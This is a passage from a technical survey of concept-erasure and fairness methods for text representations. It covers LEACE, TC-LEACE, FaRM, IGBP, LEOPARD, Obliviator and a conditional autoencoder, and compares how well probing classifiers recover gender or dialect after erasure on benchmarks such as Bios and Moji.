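Men and women have the same mean vector, (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded in the equal-means sense that LEACE guarantees. Yet the predicted occupation reveals gender every time. More generally, the theorem shows that if straight boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one group, some classifier with enough labels reveals the attribute almost completely.

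Equal means are not quite enough for the two-label guarantee either, because the guarantee depends on accuracy and equal means only rule out a lower loss. In this example, a classifier that predicts "surgeon" whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 1 would choose half of the men and none of the women.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory on Bios, using R-LACE to remove gender from BERT vectors. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most two percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. Classifiers trained to distinguish two occupations revealed little about gender. The team also trained classifiers solely to reveal gender, using labels with no fixed meaning. With four to eight labels, these classifiers recovered almost all the gender information.

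This shows what a classifier could reveal, and an ordinary occupation classifier may reveal much less. But such a classifier and an attacker together form a neural network with four to eight hidden units, so even a very small network can recover an attribute after linear erasure.

### What the task label gives away

Some of what predictions reveal about an attribute comes from the task label itself. He and colleagues separate this part, which they call imputation, from conditional leakage. They measure the association between a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute by the difference in base rates:

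$$\beta = P(y=1 \mid z=1) - P(y=1 \mid z=0)$$

β is the quantity in Zhao and Gordon's bound, except that it can also be negative. With *y* = 1 for happy and *z* = 1 for AAE, β is 0.6 on Moji's training mix and 0 on the test set.

He and colleagues measure attacks by AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who knows only the label can reach

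$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

On Moji's training mix, an attacker who sees only a tweet's sentiment can predict its dialect with an AUC of 0.8. In this mix, 80% of AAE tweets are happy and 80% of SAE tweets are sad. If the attacker scores happy tweets 1 and sad tweets 0, a random AAE tweet outscores a random SAE tweet with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tweets tie with probability 0.32, and AUC counts ties as half, which adds 0.16.

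If *h* reveals nothing about the attribute beyond the label, no attacker using *h* can do better than this, so a higher AUROC proves conditional leakage. Conditional leakage is still possible when the AUROC is lower, because the attacker may be poor at inferring the label but good at telling the groups apart among texts with the same label.

He and colleagues check for this by giving the attacker the label and comparing only texts with the same label. They call the result the conditional AUROC. It should be 0.5 if there is no conditional leakage, although a weak attacker may also score 0.5 when there is leakage.

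### Why overall and within-label guarding conflict

He and colleagues proved that, if β is not zero, a representation can be linearly guarded both overall and within each label only if its average is the same for both labels. The representation then loses its linear information about the task.

The proof compares averages. Take any linear score computed from *h*, such as a sentiment score. If there is no linear leakage within labels, its average depends only on sentiment: call it $g_1$ for happy tweets and $g_0$ for sad ones. On Moji's training mix, the average is $0.8g_1 + 0.2g_0$ for AAE and $0.2g_1 + 0.8g_0$ for SAE. The difference is

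$$0.6\,(g_1 - g_0) = \beta\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

Overall guarding requires this to be zero. Since β is not zero, $g_1$ and $g_0$ must be equal, so the score no longer separates happy tweets from sad ones on average.

A useful score therefore has to violate one of the two conditions:

| Average sentiment score | Sad AAE | Happy AAE | Sad SAE | Happy SAE | All AAE | All SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
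| Guarded within each sentiment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Guarded overall | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the overall averages match only because AAE tweets score 0.6 lower than SAE tweets with the same sentiment. This difference reveals dialect to anyone who knows the sentiment. It also narrows the gap between happy AAE tweets and sad SAE tweets from 1 to 0.4. These two kinds of tweet make up 80% of the training mix, so a linear classifier is likely to make more mistakes.

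SPLINCE preserves the covariance between *h* and the task label, so when the label and the attribute are associated in the data, it must leave linear leakage within at least one label. Nonlinear erasure has the same problem on such data. If *h* is fully independent of the attribute, any useful prediction made from it must depend on the attribute within at least one label.

When β is zero, both conditions can hold, but one does not guarantee the other. Suppose *h* is 1 for happy SAE and sad AAE tweets and 0 for the rest. On balanced data, *h* alone provides no information about dialect, but *h* and the sentiment together determine it.

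### TC-LEACE

He and colleagues' remedy, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the attribute within each label and leaves the association that the label already reveals. It uses the LEACE formula but replaces *z* with one target for each label *w*:

$$t_w = \begin{cases} z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid y=w] & \text{if } y = w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Moji's training mix, the "happy" target is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for happy AAE tweets, 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for happy SAE tweets and 0 for all sad tweets. Removing the covariance between *h* and this target gives happy AAE and happy SAE tweets the same mean. The other target does the same for sad tweets.

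For two labels and two groups, TC-LEACE removes at most two directions, compared with one for LEACE. Developers need both labels and attributes to compute the edit, but can then apply it to new texts without either. As with LEACE, the guarantee is exact only on the sample used to compute the edit. It also covers only averages, so true positive rates can still differ if one group's scores are more spread out.

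He et al. tested the method on images, not text. Their main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The two were strongly associated (β ≈ 0.77), so the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

| Image vectors | Tube, without the diagnosis | Tube, within each diagnosis | Diagnosis, linear classifier | Diagnosis, neural network |
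|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

Measured by AUROC, LEACE did better than TC-LEACE in the usual test, in which the attacker does not know the diagnosis. Within each diagnosis, the two methods leaked about the same amount, and TC-LEACE preserved much more of the linear classifier's performance. Neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

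On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the benefit was mostly limited to strongly associated pairs. The planned test for a benefit across all pairs did not reach significance. Most text benchmarks would also be difficult in practice. Bios, for example, would need a separate target for each of its 28 occupations, some of which include few people of one gender.

### When balancing the data leaves dependence behind

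If association causes these conflicts, removing it from the training data might resolve them. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) analyses when this works. The paper uses "joint balancing" to mean any resampling or reweighting with the same effect as the Kamiran–Calders weights. Joint balancing does not change the distribution of texts within each cell.

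They divide a text's features into those related only to the label, those related only to the attribute and those related to both. Balancing is sure to work under two conditions:

- Among texts with the same label, the label-only features are independent of the attribute.
- Among texts from the same group, the remaining features are independent of the label and of the label-only features.

Under these conditions, the remaining features can help predict the label only by revealing the group. After balancing, the group does not help predict the label, so the best classifier ignores these features. Its expected loss stays the same however strongly the label and attribute are associated in new data.

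Features related to both the label and the attribute break the second condition. Suppose a phrase appears in every happy tweet and every AAE tweet, but in no sad SAE tweet. In balanced data, two-thirds of the tweets with the phrase are happy, so a classifier that uses only this phrase should label them all happy. It would then label every sad AAE tweet happy and every sad SAE tweet sad. Text probably contains many weaker features of this kind, because groups often express the same mood in different words.

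Another variable that nobody balanced, such as the children in Wang and colleagues' cooking pictures, can cause a similar failure. Balancing only the labels can also make the groups less equal in size. Suppose a quarter of biographies have one label and all of these describe women, while a third of the rest describe women. Women then make up half of the set, but giving both labels equal total weight raises their share to two-thirds.

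Balancing can also create dependence where there was none. This happens when the text influences the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful. Suppose half of the reviews from each of two equally large groups are detailed, and readers favour group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed reviews rated helpful | 90% | 50% |
| Other reviews rated helpful | 50% | 10% |
| Share of detailed reviews before balancing | 50% | 50% |
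| Share of detailed reviews after balancing | 40% | 60% |

Group A has few unhelpful reviews, and most of them lack detail. Balancing gives these reviews more weight, so detail becomes associated with group B. A method that then tries to hide the group from the model will also remove useful information about detail.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this case by training BERT to predict whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful. As an artificial attribute, they changed common words such as "the" to "thexxxx" in one group and "theyyyy" in the other. They compared joint balancing with balancing the labels alone:

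| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the association | Accuracy for the worst group without the association | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.542 |
| Labels and attribute jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.060 |

Joint balancing greatly reduced the model's reliance on the artificial words but did not produce the most accurate model. Training without joint balancing, but with a penalty for dependence between the predictions and the attribute, gave higher accuracy at similar penalty strengths. Adding moderate penalties after joint balancing made performance less stable as the association changed.

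The right remedy therefore depends on how the data arose:

| Relationship in the data | Result of joint balancing | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the text, with separate features for label and attribute | Works | Joint balancing |
| The text influences the label | Stable performance, but lower accuracy than possible | Penalise dependence on the attribute, without balancing first |
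| Another variable is associated with both label and attribute | Can fail | Account for that variable too |
| Some features depend on both label and attribute | Can fail | Penalise dependence on the attribute within each label |

Developers rarely know which row describes their data. Moji and Bios are probably closest to the last row, since a person's mood or occupation influences the text, as does their dialect or gender. Even where the data meet the conditions, balancing works only if the model's representation lets the final classifier separate useful features from those related to the attribute. Balancing alone cannot ensure this, particularly when the encoder stays fixed.

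## Experiments in which a new attacker looks for the removed attribute

There is no proof that adversarial training hides an attribute, so researchers have to test each trained model. Early studies often relied on the adversary's own accuracy, which was the only measure of leakage that Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) reported. Elazar and Goldberg trained a separate attacker on the finished model's vectors and found that it could predict the attribute even when the adversary could not. Later researchers ran the same kind of test on linear erasure and found that nonlinear attackers could still predict the attribute. They then built nonlinear erasers to withstand these attackers.

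### Attacking adversarially trained models

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets, DIAL and PAN16. DIAL is Blodgett and colleagues' corpus, which is also the source of Moji. Elazar and Goldberg used its dialect labels as a proxy for race and kept only tweets whose label had a probability above 80%. PAN16 contains up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 Twitter users. Its annotators judged gender from a user's name and photograph, and age (18–34, or 35 and over) from a birth date or degree start date.

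The models predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The team first deleted the emojis and @-names that would have revealed the answer. Each experiment used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced so that guessing was right half the time.

A small recurrent network, the encoder, turned each tweet into 300 numbers. The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, with one hidden layer, and both trained on the same tweets. This made the attacker's task hard, because the encoder had been trained to hide the attribute in those tweets.

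| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no defence | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

All four models leaked when they had no defence. So did DeepMoji, a much larger encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis and used in several later studies. Attackers recovered race from its vectors 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age 67.1%.

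During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% in every case and stayed there. In the sentiment model it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, yet the new attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 other tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. The training did remove some information, reducing the attacker's lead over guessing from 14.5 points to 6.0 for race in the sentiment model, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender.

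One likely reason for the difference is that the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the attacker trains on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg tested other explanations, including that the encoder had only memorised how to remove the attribute from its training tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully removed the attribute even from the tweets it was trained on.

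They also combined parts of a leaky sentiment model with parts of a better-guarded one. The attacker was 59.3% accurate with the leaky model's word vectors and the guarded model's recurrent network, and 67.8% accurate with the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent network.

Rare words also seem to have contributed to the leakage. The team repeated the experiment ten times and compared tweets that at least nine attackers classified correctly with tweets that half of them classified correctly. The first group contained rarer words. A rare word's vector gets few updates during training, so the adversary has few chances to remove traces of race from it.

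### Strengthening the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg next tried adversaries with larger hidden layers, different values of the strength parameter λ, and several adversaries at once. The table shows the lowest attacker accuracy for each approach and the setting that produced it.

| Adversary | Race, sentiment model | Gender, mention model | Age, mention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
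| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger hidden layer | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000) | 54.3% (500) |
| Different λ | 56.8% (λ = 0.5) | 54.9% (λ = 1.5) | 53.2% (λ = 5) |
| Several adversaries | 54.8% (five) | 54.1% (five) | 55.7% (five) |

The approach that worked best for race and gender was not the best for age, and no setting stopped the attacker completely. The table shows only the best of several settings for each approach, chosen after the results were known, so each approach looks somewhat better than it would be in practice.

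Strong adversaries could prevent the model from learning its task. With λ = 5, the sentiment model did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries, training on the main task failed. Combining approaches, such as by using several large adversaries, brought no further improvement.

On tweets with the same 80% skew as Moji, the attacker recovered race with 73.5% accuracy when there was no defence and 60.6% with the standard adversary. Larger adversaries were less effective than the standard one, with attacker accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 79.5% for the undefended model. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should never trust the adversary's score and should check with a separate attacker, preferably on new data.

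### Whether the attackers succeed on new data

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of this result. The team tested the attackers for the mention-detection models on new samples, and the attackers did poorly whether the samples came from the same domain or a different one. Attackers trained on the undefended model did not generalize to new samples either. The team concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations peculiar to the original sample, which would not bias the model's decisions about new texts.

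PAN16 makes such correlations easy to find. Its 160,000 training tweets come from only 436 people, so an attacker may learn the topics and habits of particular users instead of anything general about women or older people. Dialect, by contrast, leaves traces in the wording of tweets by many thousands of people, which may be why the attack on race in the sentiment model succeeded on 166,000 unseen tweets. Those tweets came from the same corpus, however, so the result does not show that the attack would work on other kinds of text.

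### Nonlinear attacks on linear erasure

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran a similar test on word vectors debiased with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. They trained a new classifier on the debiased vectors to distinguish words that had leaned strongly male before debiasing from words that had leaned strongly female. The classifier could still distinguish them, because words with the same original lean remained close to one another.

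*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the test on GloVe vectors with newer erasers. It used a linear attacker and a nonlinear one, a support vector machine whose boundary between the sets can curve.

| GloVe vectors | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelised erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
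| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

INLP and R-LACE almost completely stopped the linear attacker but barely affected the nonlinear one. This agrees with the proof that linear guarding leaves nonlinear information in place.

Kernelised erasure applies a version of R-LACE to nonlinear features of the vectors, which it computes with a formula called a kernel. Its protection depends on the attacker using the same features, and Iskander and colleagues note that it can fail even when the attacker uses the same kernel with different settings. Their method, IGBP, was the only one that substantially lowered the nonlinear attacker's accuracy.

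### FaRM

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) had earlier addressed the same weakness with FaRM (Fairness-aware Rate Maximization), introduced in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*. They reasoned that an attacker can recognise a group because its vectors resemble one another, so FaRM trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group.

It measures this spread by the coding rate, the number of bits needed to record each vector to within an error of ε. For *n* vectors of *m* numbers each, stored as the columns of a matrix *V*, the rate is

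$$R(V) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{m}{n\epsilon^2} V V^{\top}\right)$$

Take two-dimensional vectors of length 1, with ε = 1. If all of a group's vectors point the same way, the determinant is 3 and the rate is 0.79 bits. If they point evenly in all directions, the determinant is 4 and the rate is 1 bit. FaRM maximises the average rate within the groups plus the rate of the whole set:

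$$\max\; \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n} R(V_j) + R(V)$$

$V_j$ contains the $n_j$ vectors of group *j*. A normalising step keeps every vector the same length, so each group has to spread over the same sphere instead of moving away from the others, and the groups should overlap.

Overlap is likely but not certain. For example, group A's vectors could point north, south, east and west, while group B's point north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Each group and the whole set would then have the highest possible rate, 1 bit, but a nonlinear classifier could still tell the groups apart every time.

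FaRM hid gender well but made occupation much harder to predict. On BERT vectors for Bios, it reduced a nonlinear attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, where guessing gives 53.9%. INLP left it at 94.9%. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 55.8% with FaRM and to 77.8% with INLP.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also varied the association between sentiment and dialect in tweets, using DeepMoji vectors:

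| Share of AAE among happy tweets | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, before erasure | 87.7% | 87.8% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Attacker, INLP | 69.5% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 69.9% |
| Attacker, FaRM | 54.2% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 52.1% |
| Sentiment accuracy, before erasure | 75.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| Sentiment accuracy, INLP | 75.1% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 64.5% |
| Sentiment accuracy, FaRM | 74.8% | 73.2% | 67.3% | 63.5% |

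FaRM beat INLP at every level of association and kept similar sentiment accuracy. But the attacker scored close to 50% against FaRM at the lowest and highest levels and close to 70% in the middle, so success at one level does not guarantee success at another.

A second version of FaRM trains the encoder and the task classifier together. It still spreads out the representations within each group but makes the full set of representations more compact, while the task loss preserves the information needed for the task. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used it to hide both age and gender in PAN16. With an adversarial method, attackers scored only 2.2 F1 points above the baseline on age and 1.6 on gender, but 9.1 points above it on the four combinations, such as older women. Hiding two attributes separately may therefore fail to hide their combination. With FaRM, attackers scored at most 0.7 points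 above the baseline on the combinations.

### Iterative gradient-based projection

Iskander and colleagues designed IGBP (Iterative Gradient-Based Projection) as a nonlinear version of INLP. In each round, it trains a neural network to predict the attribute and then moves every vector to the boundary where the network can't choose between the groups. If $f(h)$ is the network's score, positive for one group and negative for the other, the step is

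$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{f(h)}{\lVert \nabla f(h) \rVert^2}\, \nabla f(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the score is 3 and the gradient is (0, 2), the step subtracts (0, 1.5), which lowers the score by 1.5 × 2 = 3, to zero. IGBP uses a type of network that is linear within small regions, so the step brings the score exactly to zero unless the vector crosses into another region. With a linear classifier, the formula reduces to INLP's projection.

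Increasing the classifier's cross-entropy loss would work less well, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the right group. A vector assigned to the right group with 99% probability would move only a hundredth as far, relative to $\nabla f$, as one assigned to the wrong group with near certainty. IGBP moves even easily recognised vectors all the way to the boundary.

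On Bios with BERT vectors, the attacker was a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. IGBP lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 69.7%, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. With a BERT encoder fine-tuned to predict occupations, attacker accuracy fell from 98.5% to 65.5% and occupation accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. On tweets with DeepMoji, attacker accuracy fell from 75.7% to 56.5% and sentiment accuracy fell by one point.

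IGBP keeps nearly all the task information but lets an attacker do much better than guessing, which is a different trade-off from FaRM's. It also slows the finished system, because each new vector must pass through every round's network in turn. Iskander and colleagues ran 50 rounds in one experiment on Bios.

### TaCo

In *TaCo* (Targeted Concept Erasure), Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) removed whole components of the representation. They first reduced the vectors to 20 components, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They trained one neural network to predict gender from the components and another to predict occupation, then varied each component at random to measure how much it affected each network's output. They deleted the components that mattered most for gender relative to occupation and trained a new occupation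 classifier on the rest.

Three components from the language model RoBERTa show why it is difficult to remove gender information without losing occupation information. One accounted for 32% of the importance for gender and 5% for occupation, and responded to words such as *he* and *she*. Deleting it does little harm to occupation prediction. Another accounted for 16% of the importance for gender and 12% for occupation, and responded to biographies from occupations with a strong gender imbalance, such as dietitian and software engineer. A third mostly reflected whether someone was a professor, but still accounted for 12% of the importance for gender.

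Jourdan and colleagues tested TaCo on four encoders, using two-layer attackers. TaCo hid gender from these attackers better than INLP, R-LACE or LEACE did at similar occupation accuracy. R-LACE and LEACE did very well against linear attackers, as they were designed to. The team argues that no attacker can recover information that TaCo has deleted. This is true of the deleted components, but the remaining components also contain information about gender, and the method doesn't limit how much.

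### LEOPARD

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger developed, looks for a linear projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. It measures the difference between two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b), \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The vectors *a* and *a′* come from one group and *b* and *b′* from the other. The similarity *k* is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the vectors move apart. MMD compares the similarity within groups with the similarity between groups, and is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions.

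Suppose *h* is a single number that is −1 or 1 with equal probability in group A and always 0 in group B. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE would change nothing. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35, so LEOPARD would still detect a difference.

A developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and LEOPARD adjusts the projection to lower the MMD. LEOPARD worked better when an orthogonal version of LEACE first removed the difference in means. Without this step, some easily detected linear information remained, because MMD does not target the means specifically.

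On Bios, keeping 150 dimensions instead of 50 raised the attacker's accuracy by less than two points, to 55.9%, but raised occupation accuracy by more than 11 points, to 65.5%. When Saillenfest and Lemberger ran FaRM and its kernel-based variant, KRaM, with the same encoder and attacker, both methods resulted in higher attacker accuracy and lower occupation accuracy.

The ranking reversed on balanced tweets. FaRM and KRaM both lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. With LEOPARD at 15 dimensions, the attacker's accuracy was 57.2% and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. LEOPARD uses a linear projection, which can only remove whole directions and so discards useful information if the attribute is spread nonlinearly across many of them. FaRM and KRaM use neural networks and do not have this limit.

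### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced Obliviator, which trains an encoder to minimise the statistical dependence between the edited vectors and the attribute while maximising their dependence on the original vectors. A supervised version also maximises their dependence on the task label. According to Simai and colleagues, who compared their own method with it, Obliviator was the most effective nonlinear eraser until then.

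Obliviator measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the MMD between vectors paired with their own attributes and vectors paired with randomly chosen attributes. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when vector and attribute are independent, in which case no attacker can do better than guessing. Obliviator alternates between training the encoder and solving an eigenvalue problem, for up to 15 rounds.

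Simai and colleagues accept using HSIC to remove an attribute but not to preserve everything else. Multiplying all the edited vectors by a small number destroys no information, but it can bring their HSIC with the original vectors close to zero. The representation with the highest HSIC has therefore not necessarily kept the most information. Obliviator rescales its features, which reduces this problem but does not solve it in general.

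Obliviator lowered gender accuracy to about 56% on BERT vectors for Bios. Occupation accuracy was then about 56% with the ordinary version and 61% with the supervised one.

### The conditional autoencoder

The alternative that Simai and colleagues proposed in October 2026 is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder *e* compresses the original vector *h* into a shorter vector $r = e(h)$, and a decoder *g* tries to rebuild *h* from *r* and the attribute *z*. Training minimises

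$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - g(r, z) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(r, z)$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second penalises dependence on the attribute. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so *r* only needs to contain everything else. Developers then use *r* in place of *h*. Training requires attribute labels but no task labels.

The guarantee concerns how much information *r* keeps. Write $I(h;r)$ for the information that *r* gives about *h*, and $H(h \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty about *h* that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. Since *r* is computed from *h*, adding *z* to *h* reveals nothing more about *r*. If *r* is also independent of *z*, then

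$$I(h;r) = I(h,z;r) = I(h;r \mid z) = H(h \mid z) - H(h \mid r, z)$$

If the decoder rebuilds *h* perfectly, the last term is zero and $I(h;r)$ is as large as it can be for any representation independent of the attribute, so the autoencoder has removed only the attribute.

The theorem assumes that the rebuilding is perfect and that *r* is independent of the attribute. It does not show that training achieves either, so it does not guarantee that a particular trained model is guarded. Simai and colleagues also assume that *h* consists of the attribute and other information independent of it. This is false for Bios, where the other information includes occupation, which depends on gender.

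They tested this last assumption on artificial data with three hidden numbers, one of which they tied more and more closely to the attribute. The attacker stayed near chance throughout. The encoder kept almost all the information about the two unrelated numbers but gradually lost information about the third. When the assumption fails, the method can still hide the attribute, but it loses useful information that overlaps with it.

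On BERT vectors for Bios, the autoencoder kept about 74% occupation accuracy with the attacker at about 56%, well ahead of both versions of Obliviator. At its strongest setting in the main experiments, gender accuracy was 54.7%, where guessing gives 53.7%, and occupation accuracy was 72.3%. The results were similar with three larger or newer encoders:

| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
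|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 58% | About 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | About 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | About 63% | About 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder also trained faster. On BERT vectors for Bios, it took about 9 minutes at its longest setting, while 15 rounds of the ordinary Obliviator took about 25 minutes.

### Scores on Bios

Four studies used neural networks as attackers to predict gender from frozen BERT vectors for Bios. Their results come closest to a common comparison, but the attackers and data splits differ. Two studies used the neural network from the scikit-learn library.

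| Study and attacker | Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi: scikit-learn network | None | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| | INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| | FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Iskander and colleagues: two hidden layers of 512 units | None | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| | INLP | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| | R-LACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| | Kernelised erasure | 97.4% | 78.2% |
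| | IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger: scikit-learn network | None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| | FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| | KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| | LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Simai and colleagues: five hidden layers of 128 units | Obliviator | About 56% | About 56% |
| | Obliviator, supervised | About 56% | About 61% |
| | Conditional autoencoder | About 56% | About 74% |

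TaCo is missing because its paper reports these results only as plots, and for other encoders. FaRM appears twice, with gender accuracies of 55.6% and 58.8%, so differences of about three points between studies may reflect the set-up more than the method. The autoencoder's lead in occupation accuracy is much larger than three points. However, Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method, which makes the scores look better. They also used the strongest of three attackers for each run.

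Some loss of occupation accuracy is unavoidable. Jourdan and colleagues calculated that someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender correctly 62% of the time. If an attacker's best possible accuracy is below 62%, the representation must have lost some information about occupation.

But this limit does not explain the largest losses. If the groups are equally large, 62% accuracy implies a total difference of 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24 between the occupations of men and women. A classifier whose predictions are independent of gender must have error rates that add up to at least 0.24 across the two groups, by the reasoning behind Zhao and Gordon's bound, so it could still be up to 88% accurate. This is a fair approximation for Bios, which is close to balanced. Accuracy is only about 80% even with the unedited BERT vectors, so the fall to between 51% and 56% with FaRM and KRaM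 comes from how these methods work, and better methods can avoid much of it.

Separating the attribute from the task information before erasing it may reduce such losses. Pont and Garth (2026) report in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* that adding this step before existing erasers raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, at similar leakage.

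### When an attack fails

Although a successful attack on new texts proves that a representation leaks, a failed one shows only that one kind of attacker, with a certain amount of training data, could not predict the attribute. Simai and colleagues therefore tried three more attackers on the autoencoder's vectors: a four-layer network, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and nearest neighbours, which predicts a text's group from the most similar vectors in its training data.

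| Attacker | Gender, Bios | Race, mention tweets | Race, sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the largest group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On Bios, all three attackers scored within 0.6 to 3.1 points of guessing. On the mention tweets, the network beat guessing by 2.8 points and nearest neighbours beat it by 7.2, so testing only with the network would have missed more than half of the known leakage. On the sentiment tweets, nearest neighbours did worst of the three.

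A direct test for independence can detect traces that attackers miss. For the tweets, the team calculated the HSIC between the autoencoder's vectors and race, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. They ran this test on 20 separate samples of each size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, it found no dependence in any of them. With 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of the 20 samples of mention tweets and 10 of the 20 samples of sentiment tweets, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. The autoencoder had therefore left some information about race, which the test could detect with more data. For unedited BERT vectors, the test found dependence in every sample, even with 1,000 tweets.

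An attacker who knows how the edit works may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this on a language model's internal vectors for toxic and non-toxic prompts, with toxicity standing in for a protected attribute. After an edit that matched the two groups' means and covariances, new attackers were 71.3% accurate. When the team first undid the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. Accuracy stayed at 77.1% against the autoencoder, which compresses the vectors and has no inverse. Saillenfest and Lemberger raise the same concern about FaRM and KRaM, whose networks can in principle be reversible. LEOPARD's projection can't be reversed because it discards dimensions.

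The Bios attackers saw biographies from every occupation together, so these experiments do not test for conditional leakage, in which gender can be predicted among people with the same occupation. Even if all these attackers failed, an attacker given only nurses' biographies could still predict gender. Because occupation and gender are associated in Bios, hiding gender overall can itself cause conditional leakage.

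## A shared-benchmark comparison of leakage and performance gaps

Many debiasing methods are based on the assumption that a model will treat groups more equally if its representations hide the protected attribute. In 2022, Shen and colleagues tested this by measuring leakage and performance gaps in the same models, and found almost no relation between the two. Other studies, some of them on fine-tuned models, have found a relation for certain tasks and methods.

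### Eight models on two benchmarks

Shen and colleagues compared an undebiased model with seven debiased ones on Moji and Bios. All eight had a frozen encoder (DeepMoji for the tweets and BERT for the biographies) with two small trainable layers on top. The team chose each method's settings by DTO on the development data, trained each model five times, and then trained a neural-network attacker on the last hidden layer.

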